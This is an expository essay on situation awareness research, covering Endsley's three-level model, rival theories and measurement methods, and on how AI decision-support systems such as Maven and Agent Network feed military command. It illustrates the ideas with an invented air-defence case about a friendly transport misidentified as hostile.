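# Situation awareness in individuals, teams and systems, and AI decision support for military command

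## What situation awareness is, and how AI now feeds it in military command

Situation awareness is a person's up-to-date knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a driver joining a motorway sees a lorry in the mirror, notices that it is gaining, and judges that it will probably be alongside before the slip road ends. The term comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers use it for jobs in which the situation changes while people are dealing with it, such as flying, air traffic control, anaesthesia and commanding troops.

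Mica Endsley, whose model most of the field either uses or disputes, formally defined situation awareness in 1988. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997), a study for the US Air Force, repeats her definition, which has three parts: perceiving the "elements" of one's surroundings within a given area and period, understanding what they mean, and predicting what state they will soon be in. Researchers call these levels 1, 2 and 3. The "elements" are whatever the person's goals make relevant, so a transport pilot and a missile crew in the same area need to know different things.

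Situation awareness is easily confused with situation assessment and mental models. Situation assessment is the process of gaining situation awareness, for example by looking, asking and comparing reports. A mental model is a person's long-term understanding of how a kind of system or situation works. An air traffic controller takes years to build a mental model of how airliners descend, but their awareness that a particular airliner is descending too fast may be four seconds old and will soon be out of date.

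The idea of situation awareness developed in military aviation. According to one account, US Air Force fighter crews used the phrase after the Korean and Vietnam wars for the factor that decided a dogfight, which was often the ability to guess an opponent's next move a moment before he made it. Research in the late 1980s and early 1990s also dealt largely with fighter aircraft. Endsley and Jones then applied the idea to command through the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that Air Force colonel John Boyd used to describe combat. They treat situation awareness as a more detailed account of observing and orienting.

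That half of the loop matters more than it might seem to, because people under time pressure rarely compare several options. They recognise the kind of situation they are in, and a response comes with the recognition. Endsley and Jones cite, among other evidence, a 1993 study that classified 95% of 183 decisions by tactical commanders this way. If that is roughly right, whatever shapes a commander's picture of the situation also largely determines the plan.

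### Commanders, staffs and the common operational picture

A commander decides what a force will do and how much risk it will take, and is responsible for the result. Staff officers make those decisions possible. They work in sections, each with its own subject, such as the enemy, current operations, supply or communications. A commentary in War on the Rocks from autumn 2026 says staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the data needed to understand what is possible. Each section therefore handles part of the data, keeps a running estimate (its continuously updated judgment of its subject) and passes its conclusions up.

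Commanders struggle to see the whole situation partly because there is so much information. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition's command centre was equipped to handle more than 700,000 telephone calls and 152,000 messages a day, and cheap drones have since added to the volume. The enemy also hides, moves and plants false signs. Even a well-run staff loses some information at every handover. According to War on the Rocks, the US Army found that its commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need to decide, because staffs present unrefined data without analysing it.

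The standard remedy is a common operational picture, a display of forces and events that several headquarters or staff sections see in the same form. It is usually a map with symbols for friendly units, enemy units and things nobody has identified yet. The display settles many arguments about where things are, but people can still interpret them differently. Endsley and Jones warned that crews with different goals and experience may understand the same shared data very differently, possibly without any of them noticing. The picture also contains only what people or sensors have put into it.

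### Four jobs for AI decision support

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to find, combine, rank or recommend, but leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets itself. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) trace decision support to the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand as large decision trees. Developers now train the software on data instead, so it can process video, radar returns or intercepted speech, for which nobody could write out the rules.

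The same paper argues that criticising "military AI" in general is unproductive, because an objection to one type of system often does not apply to another. For situation awareness, it helps to separate four jobs: detecting and combining data, flagging and ranking, proposing courses of action, and summarising or drafting text. One product may do several of these jobs.

Detecting and combining is the use of AI most like the old work of the radar plotter. Image-recognition models pick out vehicles or aircraft in drone video and satellite pictures, language software extracts names and places from text, and the system puts the results on one map. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office describes it as a platform that fuses sensor data for real-time object detection.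 Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that the government owns Maven and the company Palantir develops it. Its feeds include intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps. Ukraine's Delta is another example. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, list it with two other Ukrainian systems, GisArta and Kropyva, as software that consolidates battlefield sensor data, lets users query it and provides algorithmic recommendations.

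Maven's reach has grown quickly. It had more than 20,000 active users in May 2025, when the Pentagon raised the contract ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to Today Headline's *Pentagon boosts budget for Palantir's AI software in major expansion*. Some 5,500 Marines used it in the month before an August 2026 training summit, and since 1 October 2026 a new licence has opened it to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, relaying the trade outlet DefenseScoop, calls it the emerging cornerstone of a plan to merge scattered command tools into a single operating picture. Maven is thus increasingly producing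 the common operational picture that headquarters use. This removes many discrepancies between screens, but it also means that an error in Maven's data can reach every screen at once.

Flagging and ranking follow detection. A commander cannot use ten thousand detected objects until something sorts them, and the system that sorts them determines what people look at first and, when they are busy, what they never look at. Maven also does this, and Today Headline describes it as identifying and prioritising enemy systems. The most disputed examples are Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations and to search databases of suspected combatants.

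These systems are attractive because they save time and staff. Kahn and colleagues write that, before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the imagery side of Maven, said in 2025 that Army leaders wanted units to make a thousand good decisions about targets in an hour. One person making all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, though a group sharing the work would have longer. Defense officials say that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 distinct targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war against Iran, or about 21 an hour on average. That count does not measure how well anyone understood each target.

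Some AI software goes beyond describing the situation and proposes courses of action, the candidate plans put before a commander. Staffs traditionally work up a few of these by hand. In June 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War) launched Agent Network, built on work by Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, in partnership with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps on their own, will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options within seconds. It adds that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets. These claims come from a launch announcement, not a test. Tucker's independent report (2026),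 *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, sensibly describes the rapid options as an aim and notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of them counted as viable, meaning that they could work given limits such as fuel and available forces. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action counted as viable. War on the Rocks, which reports these figures, cautions that the trial was a two-week sprint and that the vendor had cleaned the spreadsheets, normalised the data and translated the narrative material before giving the problem to its software. Much of the work of establishing what the situation was had therefore been done before timing began. An operator who took part called the output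 an "80 percent solution", and experienced planners still had to catch hidden assumptions that made some of the options unworkable.

Summarising and drafting is the newest job and has by far the most users. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models, had drawn more than 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, nine months after its launch. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August. The platform handles sensitive but unclassified work, and officials do not intend its models for combat; the department is developing separate tools for classified networks. However, some of the work done on it is close to command. The 18th Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six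 weeks with nine writers. The department says this normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that another tool, which a Pentagon task force built for security at the football World Cup, cut the time needed to write a spot report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to its makers.

The main reason to distinguish these jobs is that they fail in different ways. A detector can put the wrong symbol on the map, and a ranking can place the right one too far down the list. A proposed plan inherits every error in the picture it is based on, and may look better because it is complete. A summary can omit the most important line and still read smoothly.

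### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

Most of the American systems now fall under a single policy. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy memorandum that orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and sets up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another is GenAI.mil. The rest cover new tactics, simulation, turning intelligence into weapons, deterrence, and office work.

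The memorandum states, under the heading "Speed Wins", that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release. It requires contracts to permit "any lawful use", which rules out suppliers' limits on lawful military applications. It lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The Agent Network announcement, five months later, promises rigorous testing and operational evaluation, which is compatible with the memorandum's pace only if the testing is quick.

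Two of these provisions bear directly on situation awareness. Models may be replaced within months, so an officer who has learned where one tends to go wrong may have to learn again with another. The memorandum also measures progress by speed of deployment, operational cycle time, usage and "mission impact". It does not list whether commanders understand the situation better, though "mission impact" could be read to include it. Some critics already doubt that a person's sign-off is enough of a safeguard at this pace. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure human control.

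### An invented case: the overdue transport

The following example is invented, and kept small so that it is clear who knows what. A four-person air-defence cell guards a stretch of airspace with surface-to-air missiles. The radar operator watches the tracks, the moving symbols that stand for aircraft. The identification officer decides whether each track is friendly, hostile or unknown. The airspace liaison keeps in touch with the organisations that fly through the area and knows their schedules. The commander decides whether to fire.

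An unknown aircraft appears, heading towards the cell. An AI classifier flags it as "hostile, 0.87". If the score is an accurate probability, about 13 in every 100 aircraft that receive it are not hostile. The score is accurate only as long as today's traffic resembles the data its developers used to train and test the classifier.

The aircraft is a friendly transport with a faulty transponder, the radio that answers an electronic challenge with an identifying code. An aircraft that does not answer looks much like an enemy to both software and people. Two members of the cell each know something that would help identify it. The liaison knows that a transport is overdue, though not where it is. The radar operator saw this track's transponder signal drop out a few minutes ago, and an enemy aircraft would not normally have been sending a friendly code. Either fact alone is weak evidence, because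 transports often run late and signals often flicker, but together they strongly suggest a friendly aircraft in trouble. Neither person has mentioned what they know yet, and the commander's screen shows a symbol, the word "hostile" and a number.

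## How one person builds a picture of a situation

If the unknown aircraft in the air-defence example is 40 kilometres away and covers 8 kilometres a minute, the identification officer has less than five minutes to work out what it is. Most research on what goes on in a person's head during those minutes starts from Endsley's three-level model. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) gave the model its standard form. Her chapter in Gilson, Garland and Koonce's volume of conference papers, *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994), explains in detail how the model works.

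### The three levels and what they draw on

At level 1, perception, a tactical commander needs to know the location, number, type and capabilities of the forces on both sides, and how these are changing. At level 2, comprehension, the commander combines such elements in light of the current goal. In Endsley's example, a commander who sees three enemy aircraft flying close together in a particular area can infer something about their objectives. At level 3, projection, the commander must predict how the situation will develop, at least far enough ahead to act. A person can reach one level and fail at the next. For example, a novice in a power plant may read every dial as accurately as an expert but not know which component is failing.

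Attention is the first limit on the picture a person can build. The senses pick out simple properties such as colour, movement and proximity across a whole scene at once, but a person can examine only a few objects in detail. Once attention is fully used, a person can learn more about one track only by knowing less about another. Endsley cites Fracker's 1989 study, in which pilots divided their attention among elements according to how much each could contribute to the task.

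The next limit is working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate what they are thinking about now. Beginners do nearly all their comprehending and projecting there. Projection is particularly demanding because the person has to keep in mind the present state, the future state, the rules that lead from one to the other, and the actions that would suit the result.

Experts get round the limit by using mental models, which they keep in long-term memory. Endsley takes her account of these models from a 1986 book on induction by Holland, Holyoak, Nisbett and Thagard. In this account, the state of the world is *s*₁ now and *s*₂ a minute later. A categorising function, *P*, sorts real things into a manageable number of kinds, so *P*(*s*₁) might be "airliner, descending". A transition function, *T*′, describes how things of that kind change. The model's forecast is *T*′(*P*(*s*₁)),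 which the person can compare with *P*(*s*₂), the category the world actually fits. After enough mismatches, the person splits a category in two or corrects the rule for how its members change. The model also includes default values, so the person assumes that an object will behave as its kind normally does unless something marks it as an exception.

In this scheme, situation awareness is a mental model filled in with the details of the present moment. Endsley uses "situation model" as an equivalent term. If the filled-in model matches a familiar type of situation, the person can recall a script, a stored sequence of actions, almost instantly and with little load on working memory.

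The officer may be unsure what kind of thing the track is (*P*), or sure of that but unsure what it will do (*T*′). People can act well despite a lot of both kinds of uncertainty, but Endsley warns that a small shift in one underlying factor can dramatically change the conclusion. In the air-defence cell, one remark from the liaison about an overdue transport could change the officer's conclusion in this way.

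### Goals, data and the survival of a wrong expectation

A person's goals determine which mental model they use to decide where to look and how to interpret what they find. Psychologists call this goal-driven, or top-down, processing. In data-driven, or bottom-up, processing, something in the surroundings draws the person's attention and may change the goal, as when a warning light makes a pilot stop planning the approach and look for a fire. People need both kinds of processing. An officer needs a goal to finish an assessment without chasing every flashing symbol, but must also notice changes that could make that goal obsolete. In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Airlines flight 401 were so busy with a landing-gear light that they did not notice their aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades.

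Expectations make perception faster, which is usually helpful. People recognise an object more easily when they know its location, colour or form in advance.

A wrong expectation can persist despite contrary data for several reasons. It directs attention to the places where confirming evidence is likely to be, so the person may never look elsewhere. Contrary readings are often ambiguous, and the person interprets them with the same mental model that produced the mistake. Default values fill in missing information, which makes the picture feel complete. And if one reading doesn't fit, blaming a faulty sensor takes much less effort than rebuilding the whole picture. Stress makes the problem worse. In the experiments that Endsley reviews, people under stress tended to concentrate on central or probable sources of information and to decide before they had looked at everything available.

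Lloyd Hitchcock, an air traffic control specialist writing in Gilson and colleagues' volume, argued that faulty pictures cause far more trouble than missing ones. He gave no count of either, but the argument is plausible because a controller who has lost the picture often notices and can ask for help, while one whose picture is coherent but wrong has no particular reason to ask.

### The identification officer, level by level

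Researchers also use Endsley's levels to classify errors. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* applies this scheme to hospital incident reports. The scheme also fits the air-defence cell well.

At level 1 the officer should take in the track's position, speed, height and heading, its silence when challenged, and the fact that it was sending a friendly code a few minutes ago. If the officer was dealing with another track when the code stopped, that is a failure to monitor. If the officer saw the code and has since forgotten it, the error counts as memory loss under the scheme. The scheme also includes a category for unavailable data, which covers the overdue transport because the liaison has not mentioned it. In that case the officer lacks a piece of level 1 awareness without having done anything wrong.

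At level 2 the officer has to decide what the silence means. An officer whose mental model contains only friendly aircraft that answer and enemy aircraft that do not will conclude that the track is hostile, even after perceiving every detail correctly. In the scheme, this is an incomplete mental model. A better-trained officer may know that transponders fail but not think of it because "does not answer" normally means "not ours", an error classed as over-reliance on a default value. The classifier's label "hostile" is already an interpretation, but it appears on the screen beside the height and speed, so an officer in a hurry can easily mistake it for perceived data.

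At level 3 the officer projects the track's path, assuming that it will keep heading for the cell and arrive in five minutes. In the scheme, this is over-projecting a current trend. But the transport's crew intend to turn towards an airfield in two minutes. Someone who understood that this was a friendly aircraft in trouble would expect the turn and could wait for it. Here the level 3 error largely follows from the level 2 error, but a level 3 error can also occur without one. For example, an officer could correctly identify a transport but wrongly assume that it will keep clear of another missile battery.

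### Awareness, decision and result

Two officers can reach the same situation awareness through different processes of situation assessment. For example, one may scan the display while the other asks the liaison. The decision comes after situation awareness, and performance (how well the action turns out) depends on many factors that nobody in the cell controls.

Endsley's example is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. As she reads the accident reports, the crew had a sound rule, which was to warn a hostile aircraft and fire if it ignored the warning, but they wrongly believed this aircraft was hostile. If she is right, training the crew in decision-making would not have addressed their error.

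A commander can also have good awareness at all three levels and still make a bad decision. On another day, two enemy aircraft approach the invented cell. The commander knows that both are hostile, that the second carries the heavier weapons, and that it will come into range a minute after the first, but still fires every ready missile at the first.

Poor awareness can still lead to a good result by luck. In the example of the overdue transport, suppose the commander mistakes it for a friendly patrol aircraft that is actually on the ground with engine trouble, and holds fire. The transport lands safely. Anyone who judged the commander's awareness by the outcome would rate it as perfect, even though the commander was wrong about what the aircraft was, why it was silent and where it was going.

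Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, consider it beyond question that people sometimes perform well despite poor situation awareness and badly despite good awareness. They cite Adams, Tenney and Pew, who noted that a pilot who understands the situation very well may still fly badly because of poor coordination, and that automation can keep a flight going well when the pilot understands very little of the situation.

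Awareness is harder to separate from decisions than from results. An identification officer who thinks a track is probably hostile must still choose whether to declare it hostile or leave it as unknown, and the right choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do as well as on the evidence. A log of the engagement would record only the declaration, which is a decision, and not the belief, which is the officer's awareness.

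### Smith and Hancock: awareness as a cycle

Kip Smith and Peter Hancock thought researchers were wasting effort debating whether situation awareness is knowledge or a process. In their chapter in Gilson and colleagues' volume, they define it as "adaptive, externally-directed consciousness", which produces knowledge and action. "Externally-directed" excludes introspection, and "adaptive" means the person has learned to match their behaviour to what the task demands.

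Smith and Hancock build on the perceptual cycle of the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Information from the environment changes what a person knows, and that knowledge directs what the person does. The person's actions then sample or alter the environment, which yields new information. In the air-defence cell, the officer radios the unknown aircraft because the picture lacks information about it, and the reply, or the lack of one, changes the picture. The three-level model also allows for this, since actions feed back into the environment. But in Smith and Hancock's account the search is part of awareness itself, so a capable officer who has stopped looking does not have situation awareness, however much he or she remembers.

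Their account also explains better than Endsley's where the standard of good awareness comes from. They argue that each task has an outside arbiter, which sets the goals and the criteria for performance. If people could choose their own goals as they went along, whatever they noticed would be what they needed to notice, and everyone's awareness would be perfect. For the missile crew, the arbiter would include the rules on when to fire and the duty not to shoot down their own side. Endsley also makes relevance depend on goals, but she says less about who is entitled to set them.

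Smith and Hancock add that a stable competence, which they call the invariant at the core of the cycle, underlies all the particular pictures a skilled person forms. For air traffic control they represent it as a "risk-space". Two of its axes are the separation between a pair of aircraft and their relative velocity, and each pair occupies one point in the space. Safety thresholds divide the space into regions, each with exactly one course of action: let the aircraft proceed, issue an instruction, or take evasive action now. The point moves as the aircraft fly, and a competent controller acts before it crosses a threshold. The risk-space stays the same from sector to sector, even though the positions on the map differ.

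This elegantly describes what a controller has learned, but it is a sketch by outside observers. They do not claim that any controller's knowledge actually takes this form, and they report no test of it in the chapter. It also suits air traffic control better than war, because nobody can set firm thresholds for an opponent who is trying to deceive them.

Smith and Hancock's strongest evidence is the everyday observation that air traffic controllers who are "losing the picture" often realise it while it is happening. Knowing the state of the traffic at one moment would not reveal this, so they must also be comparing their picture with the demands of the job. Endsley's model partly covers this through the confidence people have in what they know, but Smith and Hancock make the comparison central.

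### Klein: recognition and sensemaking

Tactical commanders who decide by recognising a situation instead of comparing options are making what the psychologist Gary Klein calls recognition-primed decisions. He found that fire commanders also decide this way.

In Klein's account, recognizing a situation gives the commander four things at once: goals that make sense, cues that deserve attention, expectations about what will happen next, and a typical response. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that response, and adjusts or drops it if the imagined version goes wrong. The theory therefore explains how a picture becomes a plan, which the three-level model mostly leaves to a separate decision stage. Endsley accepts much of this and draws on Klein's fireground studies. The two accounts differ mainly in where they separate awareness from decision. If the response comes to mind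 along with the recognition, analysts draw that boundary and the commander may never experience it.

Recognition works less well when no familiar pattern fits the situation. Klein and his colleagues later developed an account of sensemaking, the deliberate effort to understand events that are confusing or contradict what a person believed. People interpret data through a frame, which may be a story, a map or a diagnosis. The frame also determines what they count as data. When an anomaly turns up, they can add to the frame, explain the anomaly away, or replace the frame.

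The identification officer might, for example, frame the situation as an attack or as an aircraft in trouble. In the attack frame, the lost transponder code is a nuisance or a trick, while in the other it is the most important fact on the screen and leads the officer to ask whether any friendly aircraft is overdue. The three-level model describes what the officer knows before and after switching frames, whereas sensemaking describes the switch itself, including how people avoid it. However, sensemaking is little help in predicting when a particular person will give up a frame, and almost any outcome looks like sensemaking afterwards.

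### Which objections survive

Endsley's model dominates the field. Stanton and colleagues list 2,253 citations for her definition and 204 for Smith and Hancock's. The model's popularity has attracted criticism, most persistently that it is linear and static and treats awareness as existing only in a person's head. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argued that the criticisms rest on misreadings. Wickens (2015), in a published response titled *Situation Awareness*, agreed with her about the misreadings and strongly endorsed the concept's practical value.

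Endsley's theory does not require people to perceive, comprehend and project in that order, though critics have read it as linear in this way. Her wording in 1994 invited this reading because she called perception "the first step" and said that people achieve projection through the two lower levels. But in the same chapter, knowledge in long-term memory directs what people perceive, and default values supply details that nobody has perceived. An expert can recognise the type of situation from two cues and only then look for the rest. The criticism still applies to anyone who uses the three levels as a checklist and assumes that more data at level 1 will lead to better understanding at level 2.

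The charge that the model is static is harder to dismiss. Endsley points to the loop in her diagram, through which people act on the environment and gather new information from it. She had also written in 1994 that awareness builds up over time and takes in the past and the near future. This shows that the model allows for change, but not how quickly a person updates a picture or what finally makes someone abandon a wrong one. The perceptual cycle and the data-and-frame account at least name the steps in those processes. A useful refinement is Wickens's distinction between awareness held in working memory and awareness held in long-term memory, which he relates to how fast things change. A track's position is out of date within seconds, while the day's flight schedule may hold until evening, so the officer can lose one and keep the other.

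Stanton and colleagues add that the model is normative, meaning it assumes there is a correct picture against which to judge a person's own. This assumption is harmless for an aircraft's identity, because the aircraft is either friendly or not. It becomes a problem at level 3, which Wickens also singles out as important and difficult. If an enemy commander has not yet chosen between two roads, there is no correct projection for the officer to match, and the officer's own action may determine which road the enemy takes. The best projection is then a range of possibilities, and an officer can be surprised even if that range was sensible.

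*Situation Awareness: Context Matters!*, a 2015 commentary, contrasts views that concentrate on structures of mind with views that treat the mind as a means of adapting to what situations demand. It criticizes the first kind for separating the mind from the world, then studying the mind and neglecting the situation. Endsley denies that her model is strictly in the head, and it does include displays, automation, workload and the environment, but only as influences on awareness. In her model, awareness belongs to a person, and a reminder stuck to a console can support it without being part of it.

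The critics describe Endsley's position more or less correctly, but that does not make it a mistake. It is sensible to ask what the identification officer knew and when, and that question needs a concept that applies to the officer. Even Stanton and colleagues say that individual models are entirely appropriate for stable tasks with an agreed right way to do them, such as a pilot's pre-flight checks. Such models are much less help in explaining why nobody combined the liaison's fact with the radar operator's. Endsley rejects the further claim that equipment can have awareness. The separate charge that the concept is circular depends largely on how researchers measure situation awareness.

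## How situation awareness is measured, and what it predicts

Researchers need to measure situation awareness separately from outcomes, because a commander who misidentifies the overdue transport can still hold fire and look well informed. Much of the research uses one of three measures: the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which scores the accuracy of people's answers about the situation; the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which measures how quickly they answer; and the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which uses their ratings of their own awareness.

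### SAGAT: stop the task and ask

Endsley introduced SAGAT in 1988. To write the questions, researchers first interview experienced operators about the job's goals, the decisions each goal involves, and what a person has to know to make those decisions. This is called goal-directed task analysis. Participants then do the job in a simulator. At moments they cannot predict, the simulation stops, the screens go blank, and each person answers some of the questions on a computer before the task resumes. Researchers score the answers against the simulator's record or, where a question calls for judgment, against the answers of experts who know the full situation.

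Suppose the air-defence cell is working through a simulated version of its problem, and the freeze comes when the unknown aircraft, track 7, is 40 kilometres away. All four members get the same three questions:

- Level 1: Has track 7 sent a friendly code in the last ten minutes? (Yes; no.)
- Level 2: What is track 7? (An attacker; a friendly aircraft in trouble; an airliner off its route.)
- Level 3: Where will track 7 be heading three minutes from now? (Towards the cell; towards the airfield; away from both.)

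| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Yes | Friendly, in trouble | Airfield | |
| Radar operator | Yes | Attacker | Cell | 1 of 3 |
| Identification officer | Yes | Attacker | Cell | 1 of 3 |
| Airspace liaison | No | Friendly, in trouble | Airfield | 2 of 3 |
| Commander | No | Attacker | Cell | 0 of 3 |
| Correct answers | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 12 |

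The overall score of 33% is the least useful number in the table. The identification officer remembers the friendly code and still believes the aircraft is attacking, so a brighter symbol for the code would not help that officer. It might help the commander, who does not know about the code. One freeze is also not enough. Four people choosing at random would get 4.7 answers right on average, so a score of 4 is no evidence that anyone knew the answers.

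The questions can also change what they measure. An identification officer who is asked about a friendly code may start to wonder about it. Researchers reduce this effect by drawing questions at random from a large set that covers every track, but they cannot rule it out.

### SPAM and SART

SPAM, which Francis Durso and colleagues developed in the mid-1990s, questions operators while the task is running and their screens are on. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when there is a quiet moment. The main score is how long the operator takes to answer correctly. An officer who has already worked out which of two tracks will come into range first might answer in two seconds. One who knows where on the screen to check might take four, and one who has to work it out from scratch might take ten.

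SPAM therefore gives people credit for knowing where to find information, whereas SAGAT does not, because it blanks the screens. This seems fairer to operators who sensibly leave details on the display instead of memorising them. However, operators who choose when to answer will tend to do so when they are least busy, which is probably not when awareness fails. Slow answers may also reflect a heavy workload rather than poor awareness.

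SART is a questionnaire that people usually fill in after the task. In its short form, they rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood the situation (*U*), how much of their attention it demanded (*D*), and how much attention they had available (*S*). The score is *U* − (*D* − *S*). An identification officer who rates understanding at 6, demand at 3 and available attention at 5 gets a score of 8. If demand rises to 6 on a busier day and the other ratings don't change, the score drops to 5, although the officer reports understanding the situation just as well.

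This formula mixes awareness with workload, which researchers need to measure separately to study how one affects the other. For example, in an experiment with unmanned inspection vehicles, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. A score that already subtracts demand could fall like that even if nobody's awareness had changed.

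SART also has the more basic problem that people do not know what they have missed. The invented commander, who got every SAGAT question wrong, might well choose 7 for understanding.

### How well the measures work

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, summarises Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, which pooled results from many studies to compare subjective with objective measures. Some studies reported moderate correlations between SART and question-based tests such as SAGAT, but most reported no significant correlation. Endsley concludes that self-ratings mainly reflect confidence and workload. That is probably right, though "no significant correlation" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many studies in this field have about two dozen participants and a study of that size will often miss a modest correlation.

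*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared two objective measures, SAGAT and SPAM, by how often each detected a difference that researchers had expected, such as between two displays or between novices and experts. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended, with real freezes, enough participants, and separate analysis of each question or level. SPAM's rate was 64%. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM's questions harmed performance or raised workload, while none of 11 found that SAGAT's freezes did so.

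Endsley invented SAGAT, and much of the evidence for it across different fields comes from her own reviews. Some findings from other researchers are less favourable. A review of sports studies found that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, perhaps because physical ability matters so much in sport. Other reviewers consider the freezes intrusive. The disagreement is partly about what counts as intrusion, since a pause that doesn't lower scores can still be unacceptable in an operating theatre.

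*Measuring Situation Awareness* identified 38 tools and found little evidence about the quality of most of them. It says SAGAT may be recommended as current best practice, which seems fair for simulator work.

### What measured awareness predicts

Designers usually want to improve situation awareness because they expect that to improve performance. Endsley's 2021 paper seemed to support this expectation strongly. The average correlation with performance was 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

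These averages left out half of the evidence. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that Endsley averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. Her reason was that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance, which is true, but she judged relevance by whether the correlation was significant. In a study with 24 participants, the median in this literature, a correlation must reach about 0.27 to be even nearly significant, so an average of such correlations will be fairly large whatever the true correlations are.

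She also gave a paper full marks for predictiveness if it contained at least one significant correlation. Bakdash and colleagues calculate that, if the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people would meet this standard 79% of the time when it tests three correlations and 41% of the time when it tests one.

They then reanalysed 38 of Endsley's 46 papers using all 241 correlations that the papers reported in detail. The correlations averaged 0.29, with a 95% prediction interval (the range in which they would expect most individual correlations to fall) of −0.19 to 0.66. So in some tasks, people who score higher on awareness may perform slightly worse.

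Even 0.29 may be too high, because fourteen of the papers mentioned a total of 139 further results without usable figures, often reporting only that they were not significant. The reanalysis also kept some papers with faulty statistics so that its results could be compared with Endsley's, and it is, by its own account, not a systematic meta-analysis.

Two systematic meta-analyses link situation awareness to better performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 265 effect sizes from 87 studies and found a moderate positive association with task performance. The other is *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020). According to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023), the 2020 meta-analysis shows that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance about equally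 well and that SART predicts it weakly. A self-rating scale designed for infantry missions did not predict performance.

A correlation of 0.29 means that differences in awareness account for about 8% of the differences in performance. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 59 of every 100 people with above-average awareness will also perform above average, compared with 50 if awareness and performance were unrelated.

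For a designer, this makes awareness scores a poor substitute for measuring performance. A new display could raise SAGAT scores in the air-defence cell, but the cell may still fire at the wrong aircraft because its rules are bad or nobody speaks up. The correlation also does not establish that awareness causes good performance, since experienced people may be better at both. A sensible trial would measure decisions as well as awareness, and state in advance which knowledge should affect which decision. For example, knowing about the friendly code should reduce wrong identifications, but there is no reason to expect it to speed up missile loading.

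The true relationship could be stronger than 0.29, because unreliable measures weaken correlations and SAGAT's reliability is uncertain. In one study of nursing students, a standard index of how consistently the questions measure the same thing ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 0.7 is a common minimum. Awareness scores also help to explain failures. If the cell identifies the wrong aircraft as hostile, the table of answers shows whether its members lacked the facts or misunderstood them, which are problems with different remedies.

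### "The crew lost situation awareness"

Accident reports often use the concept in another way, as a cause. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. At the critical time, the crew's picture of the situation was wrong or incomplete.
2. They needed the missing knowledge and could have had it.
3. With it, they would have acted differently and in time.
4. Therefore, the loss of situation awareness caused the accident.

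The argument is sound if its premises are true, but it covers only one of several causes. Critics doubt that investigators usually show that the premises are true.

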